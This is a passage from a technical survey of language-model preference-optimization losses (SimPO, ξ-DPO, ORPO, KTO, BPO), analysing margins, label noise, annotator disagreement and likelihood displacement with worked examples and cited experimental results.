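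With γ = 6 and β = 2, a pair whose responses are equally likely has an update weight of 0.998. The weight is still 0.98 when the policy already favours the preferred response by 1 in average log-probability per token, so almost every pair gets nearly full weight. Raising β to 10 lowers the weight at that separation to 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing DPO's weighting factor could make a model degenerate, and a very large γ nearly removes SimPO's.

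Fan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on shared tokens, for using small margins on close pairs. Suppose two 100-token answers are identical for their first 90 tokens. The shared part contributes nothing to the reward gap, so an average margin of 0.5 per token requires a total difference of 50 from the last ten tokens, or 5 for each. This is a drawback of using a fixed margin on pairs that differ by only a few words. But annotators may still strongly prefer one answer in such a pair, since one changed digit can make a mathematical answer wrong.

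Their other argument is that γ stands in for the reference policy's own gap, which should be small on low-gap data. Their measurements on four datasets do not fit this well. In each, the starting model's median gap between the chosen and rejected responses is zero, so the reference gap is negative in about half the pairs, and a positive constant cannot represent it there.

### How β filters out separated pairs

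The effect of γ is hard to isolate because β acts as a filter in SimPO, as it does in DPO, and shifts training towards pairs that the policy has not yet separated. Let Δ be the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token. The size of SimPO's pull on Δ is

β · σ( γ − βΔ ).

The β in front increases the pull of every pair, but the β inside the bracket reduces the pull of pairs with a positive Δ. Leaving γ aside, as Fan and colleagues do, a separated pair at Δ = 0.5 has a pull of 0.38 when β = 5, and a wrongly ordered pair at Δ = −0.5 has a pull of 4.6. At β = 10, their pulls are 0.07 and 9.9. Doubling β therefore raises the wrongly ordered pair's pull from 12 times the separated pair's to 148 times. The separated pairs stay in the dataset but have almost no further effect.

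A larger β also amplifies pairs that the model orders wrongly, which is a drawback because some of them are mislabelled. A developer cannot use β to weaken the correctly ordered pairs without strengthening the wrongly ordered ones.

The margin γ moves the point where filtering begins, and the pull starts to fade, from around Δ = 0 to around Δ = γ/β. With β = 10, adding γ = 3 raises the pull at Δ = 0.5 from 0.07 to 1.2. Increasing β alone makes the filter sharper but also lowers the margin per token, γ/β, so tuning the two settings separately can be misleading.

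### ξ-DPO: a margin expressed as a ratio

Fan and colleagues designed ξ-DPO to replace both settings with one. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method uses the ratio

m = ( a_w − a_l ) / | a_w + a_l |.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so m lies between −1 and 1. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, m is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Multiplying both averages by β would leave the ratio unchanged, which is why β drops out. The loss is

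L_ξ = E[ LeakyReLU( ξ − m )² ],

where ξ is the target for the ratio. LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. A pair below the target feels a pull proportional to the remaining distance, while a pair above it feels almost none. During each update, the method treats the denominator of m as a constant.

For a hard label, the squared loss is lowest at m = ξ, while SimPO's objective has no finite optimum. The two are therefore not equivalent, although Fan and colleagues present them as such. If annotators disagree and the function shrinks negative numbers to zero, the best ratio is (2p − 1) · ξ, which is linear in agreement, as in IPO. With ξ = 0.35, the target is 0.07 for a 60% majority and 0.34 for 99% agreement.

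Unlike IPO's loss, this one barely pulls back pairs that have passed the target. When Fan and colleagues removed LeakyReLU and kept the plain square, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. Rewards fell for chosen responses and rose for rejected ones. Setting the pull to exactly zero gave 57.2%, so the harm came from pulling pairs back. IPO may suffer less from this because it measures its gap from the reference policy, but the result is a reason to be cautious about losses that penalise gaps on both sides of a target.

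To choose ξ, a developer uses the untrained policy to calculate m for every pair in the dataset, then takes the 95th percentile for low-gap data or the 99.9th for high-gap data. At the 95th percentile, one pair in twenty starts beyond the target and has little influence. Small departures from these percentiles did little harm. On a low-gap dataset, the win rate stayed between 56.4% and 57.5% for percentiles from 90 to 95, and on a high-gap dataset it stayed between 32.4% and 33.2% for percentiles from 97 to 99.9.

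Using the wrong rule lowered the win rate much more on the low-gap Llama-3 data than on the high-gap Mistral data. On the Llama-3 data, using the 99.9th percentile cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. On the Mistral data, using the 95th percentile cut it from 33.2% to 29.3%. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing which type of data one has, and one cannot tell this from the measured gaps.

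| Dataset | Type assigned | 95th percentile of m | 99th percentile of m | ξ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | High gap | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3, version 0.2 | Low gap | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | High gap | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | Low gap | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The two Llama-3 datasets have almost the same distribution, and the "low gap" one is slightly wider. Mistral's is the narrowest at both percentiles, yet Fan and colleagues classify it as high-gap. They assign the type from the reward model that ranked the responses, because they reason that a strong reward model can separate responses of similar quality and a weaker one detects only large differences. But for each prompt in the Llama-3 data, Meng and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of several sampled responses with the lowest-scoring one, whichever reward model they used. A stronger reward model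 need not produce closer pairs under that procedure, and may just produce more reliable labels.

A target ratio of 0.35 requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's, whereas a ratio of 0.90 requires it to be 19 times as far. Almost no pair can reach the second target, so it mainly keeps the pull to separate the two responses strong. Why this helps with one ranking of Llama-3's responses but ruins the model with another remains unexplained.

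The best settings for SimPO add to the doubt. Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3 on the version 0.2 data, which Fan and colleagues call low-gap. These values are far above those used for the original Llama-3 data, but the theory predicts smaller ones. ξ-DPO still did well as a tuning method, with length-controlled win rates 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's on the four datasets. On a test of writing database queries, which can be checked objectively by running them, the two methods were nearly level at 69.0% and 68.7%.

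### The ORPO loss

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) show with a small experiment why fine-tuning on the chosen responses needs a comparison with the rejected ones. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model only on the chosen responses of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and the probability of the rejected responses rose as well. The model learned the general style of the data, which both responses share, but not which response was better.

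Let q(y) be a response's average probability per token, in the sense of a geometric mean, so that log q(y) is its average log-probability. Its odds are q(y) / (1 − q(y)). The loss is

L_ORPO = E[ −log q(y_w) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) ) ].

The first term rewards imitation of the chosen response. The second is small when the chosen response has much higher odds than the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO resembles other reference-free losses because it normalises by length and has no reference policy, but is distinguished by its use of odds.

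ORPO's imitation term does not contain the rejected response, and its pull on log q(y_w) is 1 for every pair, however strong the preference. This does little harm when the chosen response is good, but given a pair with UltraFeedback scores of 3 and 2.5 out of ten, ORPO copies a poor response as strongly as it would an excellent one. For this term, the absolute quality of the chosen response matters more than the strength of the preference.

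Labelling each pair several times would soften the effect. If 60% of annotators preferred the first response and 40% the second, the model would imitate the two in those proportions, whereas with the usual single label it imitates only the recorded winner.

The odds term does react to the gap between the responses, but only as the model sees it. If R is the ratio of the chosen response's odds to the rejected one's, the term's pull on log q(y_w) is

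λ · [ 1 / (1 + R) ] · [ 1 / (1 − q(y_w)) ].

The first bracket falls from one half towards zero as the model separates the responses, much like DPO's weighting factor. The second bracket grows with the response's probability, from 1.25 at q = 0.2 to 10 at q = 0.9. Hong and colleagues say at one point that the second bracket amplifies updates when the probability is low, but their formula gives the reverse.

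In most practical settings, the imitation term dominates the odds term. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral-7B. If both responses have q = 0.5, the odds term's gradient with respect to the chosen response's log q then has magnitude 0.1, a tenth of the imitation term's. Early in training, the loss treats a weak pair and a strong pair with similar probabilities nearly identically.

With many labels per pair, the odds term on its own would be lowest at R = p / (1 − p). At 80% agreement this ratio is 4, as when the chosen response has q = 0.8 and the rejected one has q = 0.5. In DPO, a developer can adjust β to change how far a given level of agreement moves the policy, but ORPO's original odds term has no such temperature inside the σ. Raising λ gives the term more weight relative to imitation without changing the ratio that minimises it. At p = 1 that ratio is infinite, as in DPO.

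Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities to avoid suppressing the rejected response too harshly. When q is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the log of the probability ratio is 0.47, while the log of the odds ratio is 1.39. A loss based on odds therefore falls with less separation between the two responses. When they tried the probability ratio instead, the rejected responses' log-probabilities dropped much faster. The advantage shrinks for unlikely responses, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

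### Little direct evidence on ORPO and strength

No experiment appears to have compared ORPO trained on weak pairs with ORPO trained on strong pairs, all else equal. Hong and colleagues varied the model, the dataset and λ, but not agreement, the external reward gap or a strength label. The claims about strength above follow from the formula, and nobody has measured how much they matter.

The λ experiment comes closest to testing the effect of preference strength, since λ changes how strongly training separates the two responses in each pair. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, but the gap between them widened. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn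 questions, the model trained with λ = 1.0 was worse than the λ = 0.1 model at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at role play, humanities and science questions. However, each λ applied equally to weak and strong pairs, so the experiment does not compare the two.

The two versions of the Llama-3 data provide a second, inconclusive piece of evidence about the effect of imitation. When Meng and colleagues switched to the stronger reward model for ranking responses, ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 38.1%. Better rankings should help a method that imitates the chosen responses. But IPO, which has no imitation term, gained more, from 35.6% to 46.8%, so the improvement can't be attributed to imitation alone. The new rankings also changed which responses the model trained on, how good the chosen ones were and how many labels were right.

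In another test, Meng and colleagues isolated the effect of imitation by adding an imitation term to SimPO on the version 0.2 data. The length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. Imitating the chosen responses can therefore make a model much worse at open-ended chat while still protecting other skills. Finding out whether weak pairs cause the drop in win rate would require repeating the test with the imitation term switched off only for those pairs.

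## KTO: judging each response separately

KTO drops the pairwise comparison that ORPO combines with imitation of the chosen response. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) designed KTO for feedback on individual responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is cheaper to collect and more plentiful than preference pairs. Each training example consists of a prompt, one response and a label marking the response as desirable or undesirable.

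### The loss and its reference point

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from studies of gambling choices, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. KTO imitates this with the S-shaped function σ. Let u be a response's log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), so that DPO's gap h is the chosen response's u minus the rejected one's. The value of a response is

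v = λ_D · σ( β(u − z₀) ) if it is desirable,

v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − u) ) if it is undesirable,

and the loss is

L_KTO = E[ λ − v ],

where λ is whichever of the two weights, λ_D or λ_U, goes with the label.

The reference point z₀ is the average of u over responses the policy generates, which equals the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. A desirable response therefore has to gain more probability than the policy's typical output. If training raises u for everything the policy generates, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

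Generating responses to measure z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of training examples. They pair each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat z₀ as a constant when computing the update. For example, four mismatched pairs with log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0 give z₀ = 1. With β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1, a response with u = 23 has a loss of 0.1 if it is labelled desirable and 0.9 if it is labelled undesirable.

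The benefit of this estimate seems to depend on the data. In the original paper, fixing z₀ at zero lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 4.0 points on school mathematics and 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a similar loss that omits the KL term, and found that one clearly outperformed the other on each dataset but neither was better overall. Computing the term could lengthen training by 60%. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), which trained models to respond safely in Singlish, reports unstable rewards and gradients with KTO and suggests that the reference point may be the cause.

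The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default and mainly correct for imbalance between the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desirable examples be between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, this means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest making the undesirable product the larger one for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

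### What splitting a pair discards

Most public preference data come in pairs, so Ethayarajh and colleagues label every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. If one UltraFeedback pair has scores of 9 and 8.5 out of ten and another has scores of 3 and 2.5, the response with 8.5 is labelled undesirable and the response with 3 desirable. KTO then pushes the probability of the very good response down and that of the poor one up, while DPO would only widen the gap within each pair.

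The split also removes any record of which two responses the annotator compared, so there is no longer a pair to which a strength label or an external reward gap could apply. The split data preserve only how often each response won. A response that beat one rival and lost to another has one label of each kind, and with equal weights these labels cancel, even if the win was overwhelming and the loss was narrow. Some conversions also discard the count. For its KTO runs, *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) split each pair and removed duplicates, so a response that had won three times would count once.

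*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that adding the same amount to the log-ratios of both responses does not change a pairwise loss such as DPO's. This shift does change KTO's loss unless z₀ moves by the same amount, so KTO constrains the overall level of the log-ratios, which DPO leaves free.

KTO could still use graded feedback, one response at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, but do not test, treating responses that score above some threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight. This would restore information about how good each response is, but not about how far apart two responses are.

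### Which examples stop affecting training

Write z for u − z₀. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of the loss on a desirable response is

dL/du = −λ_D · β · σ(βz) · [ 1 − σ(βz) ].

For an undesirable response, the slope is positive and λ_U replaces λ_D. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to h is −β · [ 1 − σ(βh) ]. KTO has an extra factor of σ because it maximises σ itself rather than its logarithm.

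That factor matters most for examples the model gets badly wrong. The table shows the size of the pull at β = 0.1, as a multiple of its value at the start of training. The first column is z for a desirable response under KTO and h for a pair under DPO.

| z or h | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −46 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| −22 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 46 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Under both DPO and KTO, the gradient weight shrinks for examples that the policy has already learned. For badly misranked examples, it nearly doubles under DPO but falls almost to zero under KTO.

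If someone marks a false answer as desirable by mistake, the rest of the data will tend to push that answer's probability down. Under KTO, the further the probability falls, the more weakly the wrong label pushes it back up. This protection only develops during training. At the start, u and z₀ are zero for every example, so every example, including the mislabelled one, pulls with its maximum strength.

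The same thing happens to a correct label that conflicts with most of the data. For example, an answer may give the right date for an obscure treaty, while most of what the model learns from other examples raises the probability of a more famous date. KTO's gradient on the correct answer gradually shrinks, whereas DPO's would grow. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more epochs. At β = 0.01, a desirable response at z = −46 still has 95% of the maximum σ(1 − σ) factor. But so does a mislabelled response at the same z, so lowering β removes much of the protection against labelling errors.

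Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the shape of the curve by replacing σ with log σ, which weights single responses the way DPO weights pairs, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 42.5% on school mathematics and from 52.6% to 43.2% on the reasoning tasks. The drops are large, but they did not vary the share of wrong labels, so it is unclear whether ignoring mislabelled examples caused the difference.

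### Majorities of 51% and 99%

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers response a to response b, and that each vote becomes two single labels. Response a is then desirable in a share p of its labels and undesirable in the rest. With both weights at 1 and z₀ held fixed, the average loss on a is

p · [ 1 − σ(βz_a) ] + (1 − p) · σ(βz_a) = p − (2p − 1) · σ(βz_a),

and its slope is

−(2p − 1) · β · σ(βz_a) · [ 1 − σ(βz_a) ].

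For any p above one half, this slope is negative at every finite z_a, so raising the log-ratio of a always lowers the loss. The sign is reversed for b, so reducing its log-ratio always lowers the loss. The size of the majority changes only the factor 2p − 1, which multiplies the whole slope and doesn't change where it reaches zero.

| Agreement p | DPO's best h, β = 0.1 | IPO's best h, τ = 0.1 | KTO's best gap | KTO's pull, relative to p = 1 |
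|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3.0 | infinite | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 | infinite | 0.98 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 | infinite | 1 |

Strength therefore affects how fast KTO moves a response but not where it ends up. Speed can matter a lot in practice because training runs are finite. In a simplified case where gradient descent moves z_a directly in very small steps at β = 0.1, a response with 80% agreement has reached 16 by the time one with unanimous labels reaches 22. A response with 60% agreement has reached 6.4, and one with 51% only 0.7. A short run therefore gives higher values to responses with stronger agreement, but further training would gradually erase these differences. If each pair has only one hard label, the speeds are also equal, unless the network treats similar pairs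 alike.

With unequal weights, both responses in a pair can rise when the preference between them is weak. If λ_D is 1.5 and λ_U is 1, a response rises whenever more than 40% of its labels are desirable, so both responses rise if the majority is smaller than 60%.

KTO's resistance to noise comes from the same algebra. If annotators all agree but a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, p becomes 1 − ε, and the flips slow training without changing its direction as long as ε is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally, for pairs, that minimising a symmetric loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones. A loss is symmetric if its values at z and −z add up to the same constant for every z, as they do for σ. This property helps when the minority labels are mistakes, but when they record a real difference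 of opinion, training turns even a bare majority into a near-certain preference.

### The theorem on contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's majority behaviour as an advantage over DPO. They proved in 2024 that if the reference policy favours b, the minority's choice, strongly enough, the best DPO policy remains more likely to produce b than a, while the best KTO policy with equal weights always produces a. The DPO result follows from the formula for DPO's best gap, which is measured from the reference policy.

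The KTO half of the theorem assumes a fixed reference point z₀, as the derivation above does, but z₀ is a KL divergence and changes with the policy. Suppose that a and b are the only possible responses and that the reference policy makes b e⁶⁰ times as likely as a. A policy that always produces a has a KL divergence equal to a's own log-ratio, so z_a is zero and σ(βz_a) is one half. A policy that produces each response half the time has z_a = 30 and z_b = −30. At β = 0.1 and 60% agreement, the losses on the two responses add up to 0.90 for the first policy and 0.82 for the second, so always producing a does not minimise the loss as written. Training still pushes the policy towards a because its updates ignore the dependence of z₀ on the policy. The theorem is therefore better read as describing the direction of the updates.

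Following the majority is not necessarily desirable. The DPO outcome that Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise with the theorem is the same trade-off RLHF makes. They themselves warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They add that it could make people's preferences more uniform, since the models people use affect what they prefer.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes instead that KTO with equal weights has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Its proof applies the logit to preferences, as Azar and colleagues did for DPO. But KTO's loss contains no logit, and the calculation above shows that the optima differ whenever annotators disagree.

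Training on single labels does not necessarily lead to this result. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) also trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels but uses −log σ, and proves that the resulting loss is an upper bound on DPO's. With conflicting labels and a fixed reference point, that loss is lowest at z_a = logit(p)/β, a finite target that grows with agreement and equals 13.9 at 80% agreement and β = 0.1. The paper reports results on par with DPO and KTO on paired data, which seems inconsistent with the large drop that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw when they made a similar change. The difference in how the two methods set their reference points may explain this. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) prefers the logarithmic version, arguing that it preserves informative gradients across examples.

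### When to prefer KTO or DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is naturally binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the data contain little noise and few intransitive (cyclic) preferences. If there is enough noise or intransitivity, they expect KTO to do better because of its better worst-case behaviour.

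Two experiments directly support the advice on binary data. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO on as little as 10% of the desirable responses, with λ_D raised to compensate, still beat one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. A Mistral-7B model trained with KTO on only one response per prompt, so that no pairs remained, scored slightly above its DPO counterpart, though the error bars overlapped.

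The evidence on noisy pairs is indirect. KTO matched or beat DPO on several public datasets, and Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to noise in those datasets. They did not add noise to a clean dataset or remove it from a noisy one, so other differences between the losses could explain the results.

Later work confirms that flipped labels harm DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found plain DPO highly sensitive to the change. In a similar experiment, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found DPO and SimPO the most sensitive of the methods it tested. Both papers focus on fixing DPO, and no one seems to have run a controlled comparison with KTO at rising flip rates yet. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) builds on KTO for a different purpose. It modifies several losses to reflect how people misjudge probabilities, so that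 training on old data could match training on fresh samples.

DPO users can also correct for flipped labels instead of switching to KTO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the DPO loss, but it requires an estimate of the flip rate, which KTO does not. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove for a family of losses including DPO and IPO that errors on new pairs can stay near zero as flips increase, provided that the data are plentiful and the two kinds of example are easy to tell apart. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in the Helpful and Harmless dataset are noisy, so whether DPO copes with such data may depend on how easy the examples are to tell apart.

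The case for KTO on intransitive data is weaker, because the theorem covers contradictory votes on one pair, not cycles. In a cycle of three responses with one label for each comparison, every response wins once and loses once. KTO's labels therefore cancel and produce no net gradient, while DPO's loss is lowest when all three implicit reward gaps are zero. The gaps are already zero at the reference policy, so neither loss changes them from there. If training on other prompts then widens the gaps, DPO pushes them back towards zero and KTO does not.

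## BPO: keeping the chosen response from becoming less likely

The log-ratio gap h can grow because the chosen response becomes more likely, because the rejected one becomes less likely, or because both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. DPO's loss depends only on h, so the same gap gives the same loss in all three cases. The third case is called likelihood displacement, and Sun and colleagues designed BPO to prevent it.

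Suppose training changes a policy's probabilities for one prompt as follows.

| Response | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |
| Rejected | 10% | 0.1% | −4.61 |
| Everything else | 50% | 79.9% | +0.47 |

The gap h is now about 3.9. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the policy is now half as likely to produce the preferred response.

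The same thing happens in real training runs. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero, while the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards kept growing. The outcome was milder in a vision-language experiment in *ACPO* (2026), where the chosen reward rose and then fell back to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. Because the chosen reward was still positive, the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start of training, and the model had lost only part of its earlier gain.

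### Why the chosen response falls

Ma, Shi and colleagues point out in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that DPO's loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's, by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example above, that ratio is 4 at the start. But training changes the probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. If the policy were a lookup table with one adjustable score per response, a DPO step on this pair would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. The chosen response's log-probability would rise by 0.7 for every 1.3 that the rejected one's fell. The imbalance can therefore explain why the rejected response's log-probability changes faster, but not why the chosen one's falls.

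Sun and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of the chosen response is harder than lowering that of the rejected one, because the model must favour very specific tokens to raise it, while any alternative text can take probability from the rejected response. Difficulty cannot be the whole cause, because the chosen response can also become less likely when each response is a single token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". They call the first outcome catastrophic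 and the second benign.

Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each token also has a vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of the chosen token's vector, and the remaining direction may raise some third token's score more than the chosen token's.

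An example with two-number vectors shows this. The first number stands for agreement and the second for mildness, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, −1) and "Yes" at (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2 + 2 = 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4, each multiplied by the size of the step. If "No" starts with most of the probability and "Yes" starts with somewhat more than "Never", "No" loses probability even though its score has not changed.

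### Similar responses suffer most

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. When Pal and colleagues introduced DPOP, they had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but this number did not predict the fall. So "near-identical" has to mean similar inside the model, and two texts can be similar in this way even if they are worded differently.

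The damage was greatest in a safety test. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. Training with DPO cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the loss did.

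Two refusals are similar and the preference between them is presumably slight, so displacement coincided with weak preference in this dataset. This need not happen in other data, since one wrong digit can create a strong preference between very similar texts, and the preference between two good poems on different subjects can be weak even though the texts are dissimilar. CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, regardless of what annotators thought of either.

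Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, link displacement to pairs with a small external reward gap. But their training curves for small-gap and large-gap pairs show the loss, ranking accuracy and reward margin, not the chosen response's log-probability. They also found that the two responses in a pair tended to be closer together, according to a separate text-embedding model, when the rating gap was larger. Their explanation requires the opposite, and they suspect the embedding model is at fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also blame "small margin" pairs, but they mean pairs in which the reference model assigns similar probabilities to both responses. Neither paper shows that displacement varies with agreement, the external reward gap or strength labels.

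### The balanced margin

BPO replaces the difference between the two implicit rewards with the smaller of two separate movements. Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards, β times each response's log-ratio. The balanced margin is

m = min( r_w, −α · r_l ), with α between 0 and 1,

and with DPO's logistic function the loss is

L_BPO = −E[ log σ(m) ].

In the opening example, r_w is −0.07 and −r_l is 0.46. At α = 1 the margin is therefore −0.07, and BPO's loss has risen from 0.69 to 0.73 while DPO's has fallen.

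Only the smaller term has a gradient, so each update moves the model's parameters in one of two directions:

- if r_w < −α · r_l, along β · σ(−r_w) · ∇ log π(y_w|x), which raises the chosen response;
- otherwise, along −αβ · σ(α · r_l) · ∇ log π(y_l|x), which lowers the rejected one.

At the start both rewards are zero, so the second rule applies and the first update lowers the rejected response. The chosen response then lags behind, so it gets the next update. Sun and colleagues say that using one gradient instead of two halves the computation. The saving must be smaller than that, because comparing the two terms still requires the model to process both responses.

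A smaller α scales down each update on the rejected response but pushes that response down further over a whole run. Sun and colleagues describe a smaller α as easing the penalty on rejected responses, which is true only of single updates. The two terms balance when −r_l = r_w / α, so at α = 0.5 the rejected response has to fall twice as far as the chosen one rises. If the two moved independently, that would take about four updates on the rejected response for every one on the chosen response, and about eleven at α = 0.3. The best settings in their tests were 0.5 with the logistic function and 0.3 with a hinge, so BPO worked best when it pushed rejected responses down further than it raised chosen ones.

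### What the theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that if the balanced margin of a pair is at least c, then

π(y_w|x) ≥ e^(c/β) · π_ref(y_w|x).

The margin is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is r_w, so if the margin is at least c, r_w is too. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 means that the chosen response has become at least 148 times as likely as it was. A margin of −0.07 means only that it has kept at least about half its probability, and in the opening example it kept about half. The theorem thus describes pairs on which BPO has already succeeded, and does not prove that training will bring any given pair to a positive margin.

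If the logistic BPO loss on a pair is below log 2, or about 0.69, the margin is positive, so the chosen response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely. A DPO loss below 0.69 doesn't guarantee either change. This check only works on individual pairs, because a low average loss can include pairs whose probabilities moved the wrong way.

Very similar responses are again the hard case. If the network can only move both rewards together, so that r_w = r_l = r, the margin is the smaller of r and −αr, which is never above zero. BPO can then at best return both responses to their probabilities under the reference policy. This prevents displacement, but the model learns nothing from the pair.

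Another method, bounded DPO, has a guarantee that applies from the first step. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking DPO*). If the mixture is half of each, the chosen response's probability never falls below half its reference value, provided that every step lowers the loss on that pair. BPO would do better under the same condition, because its margin starts at zero and could only grow. But real training updates many pairs at once, and a step that lowers the loss on most of them may raise it on one.

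### Which response moves, and when it stops

The balanced margin determines which response's probability changes, and the outer function applied to the margin determines by how much. With the logistic function, the weight σ(−m) is positive at every finite margin, so a unanimous pair has no finite target margin, just as in DPO. The only limit is that a probability cannot exceed 1. BPO's loss keeps falling until the policy writes the chosen response every time, whereas DPO's loss can approach zero with the chosen response at almost any probability, as long as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

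Sun and colleagues also tried the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once m reaches 1. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, training on a pair stops when the chosen response's log-ratio has risen by 10 and the rejected one's has fallen by 20. The log-ratio of a short answer such as "No" may never rise by 10, because if the answer starts with a probability of 40%, its log-ratio can rise by at most 0.9.

BPO also differs from DPO when annotators disagree about a pair. Suppose that a share p of many annotators prefers the chosen response. At α = 1, BPO's logistic loss is lowest at r_w = logit(p) and r_l = −logit(p). The gap between the two is 2 logit(p), twice DPO's gap of logit(p).

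With a smaller α, weak majorities have no effect. When the rejected response becomes slightly less likely than it was at the start, the majority's labels lower the loss in proportion to αp, and the minority's raise it in proportion to 1 − p. The total loss therefore falls only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + α), which is 67% at α = 0.5 and 77% at α = 0.3. The table gives the best log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses at β = 0.1, assuming that both can move freely. Where several values for the chosen response are equally good, it gives the one nearest the reference policy.

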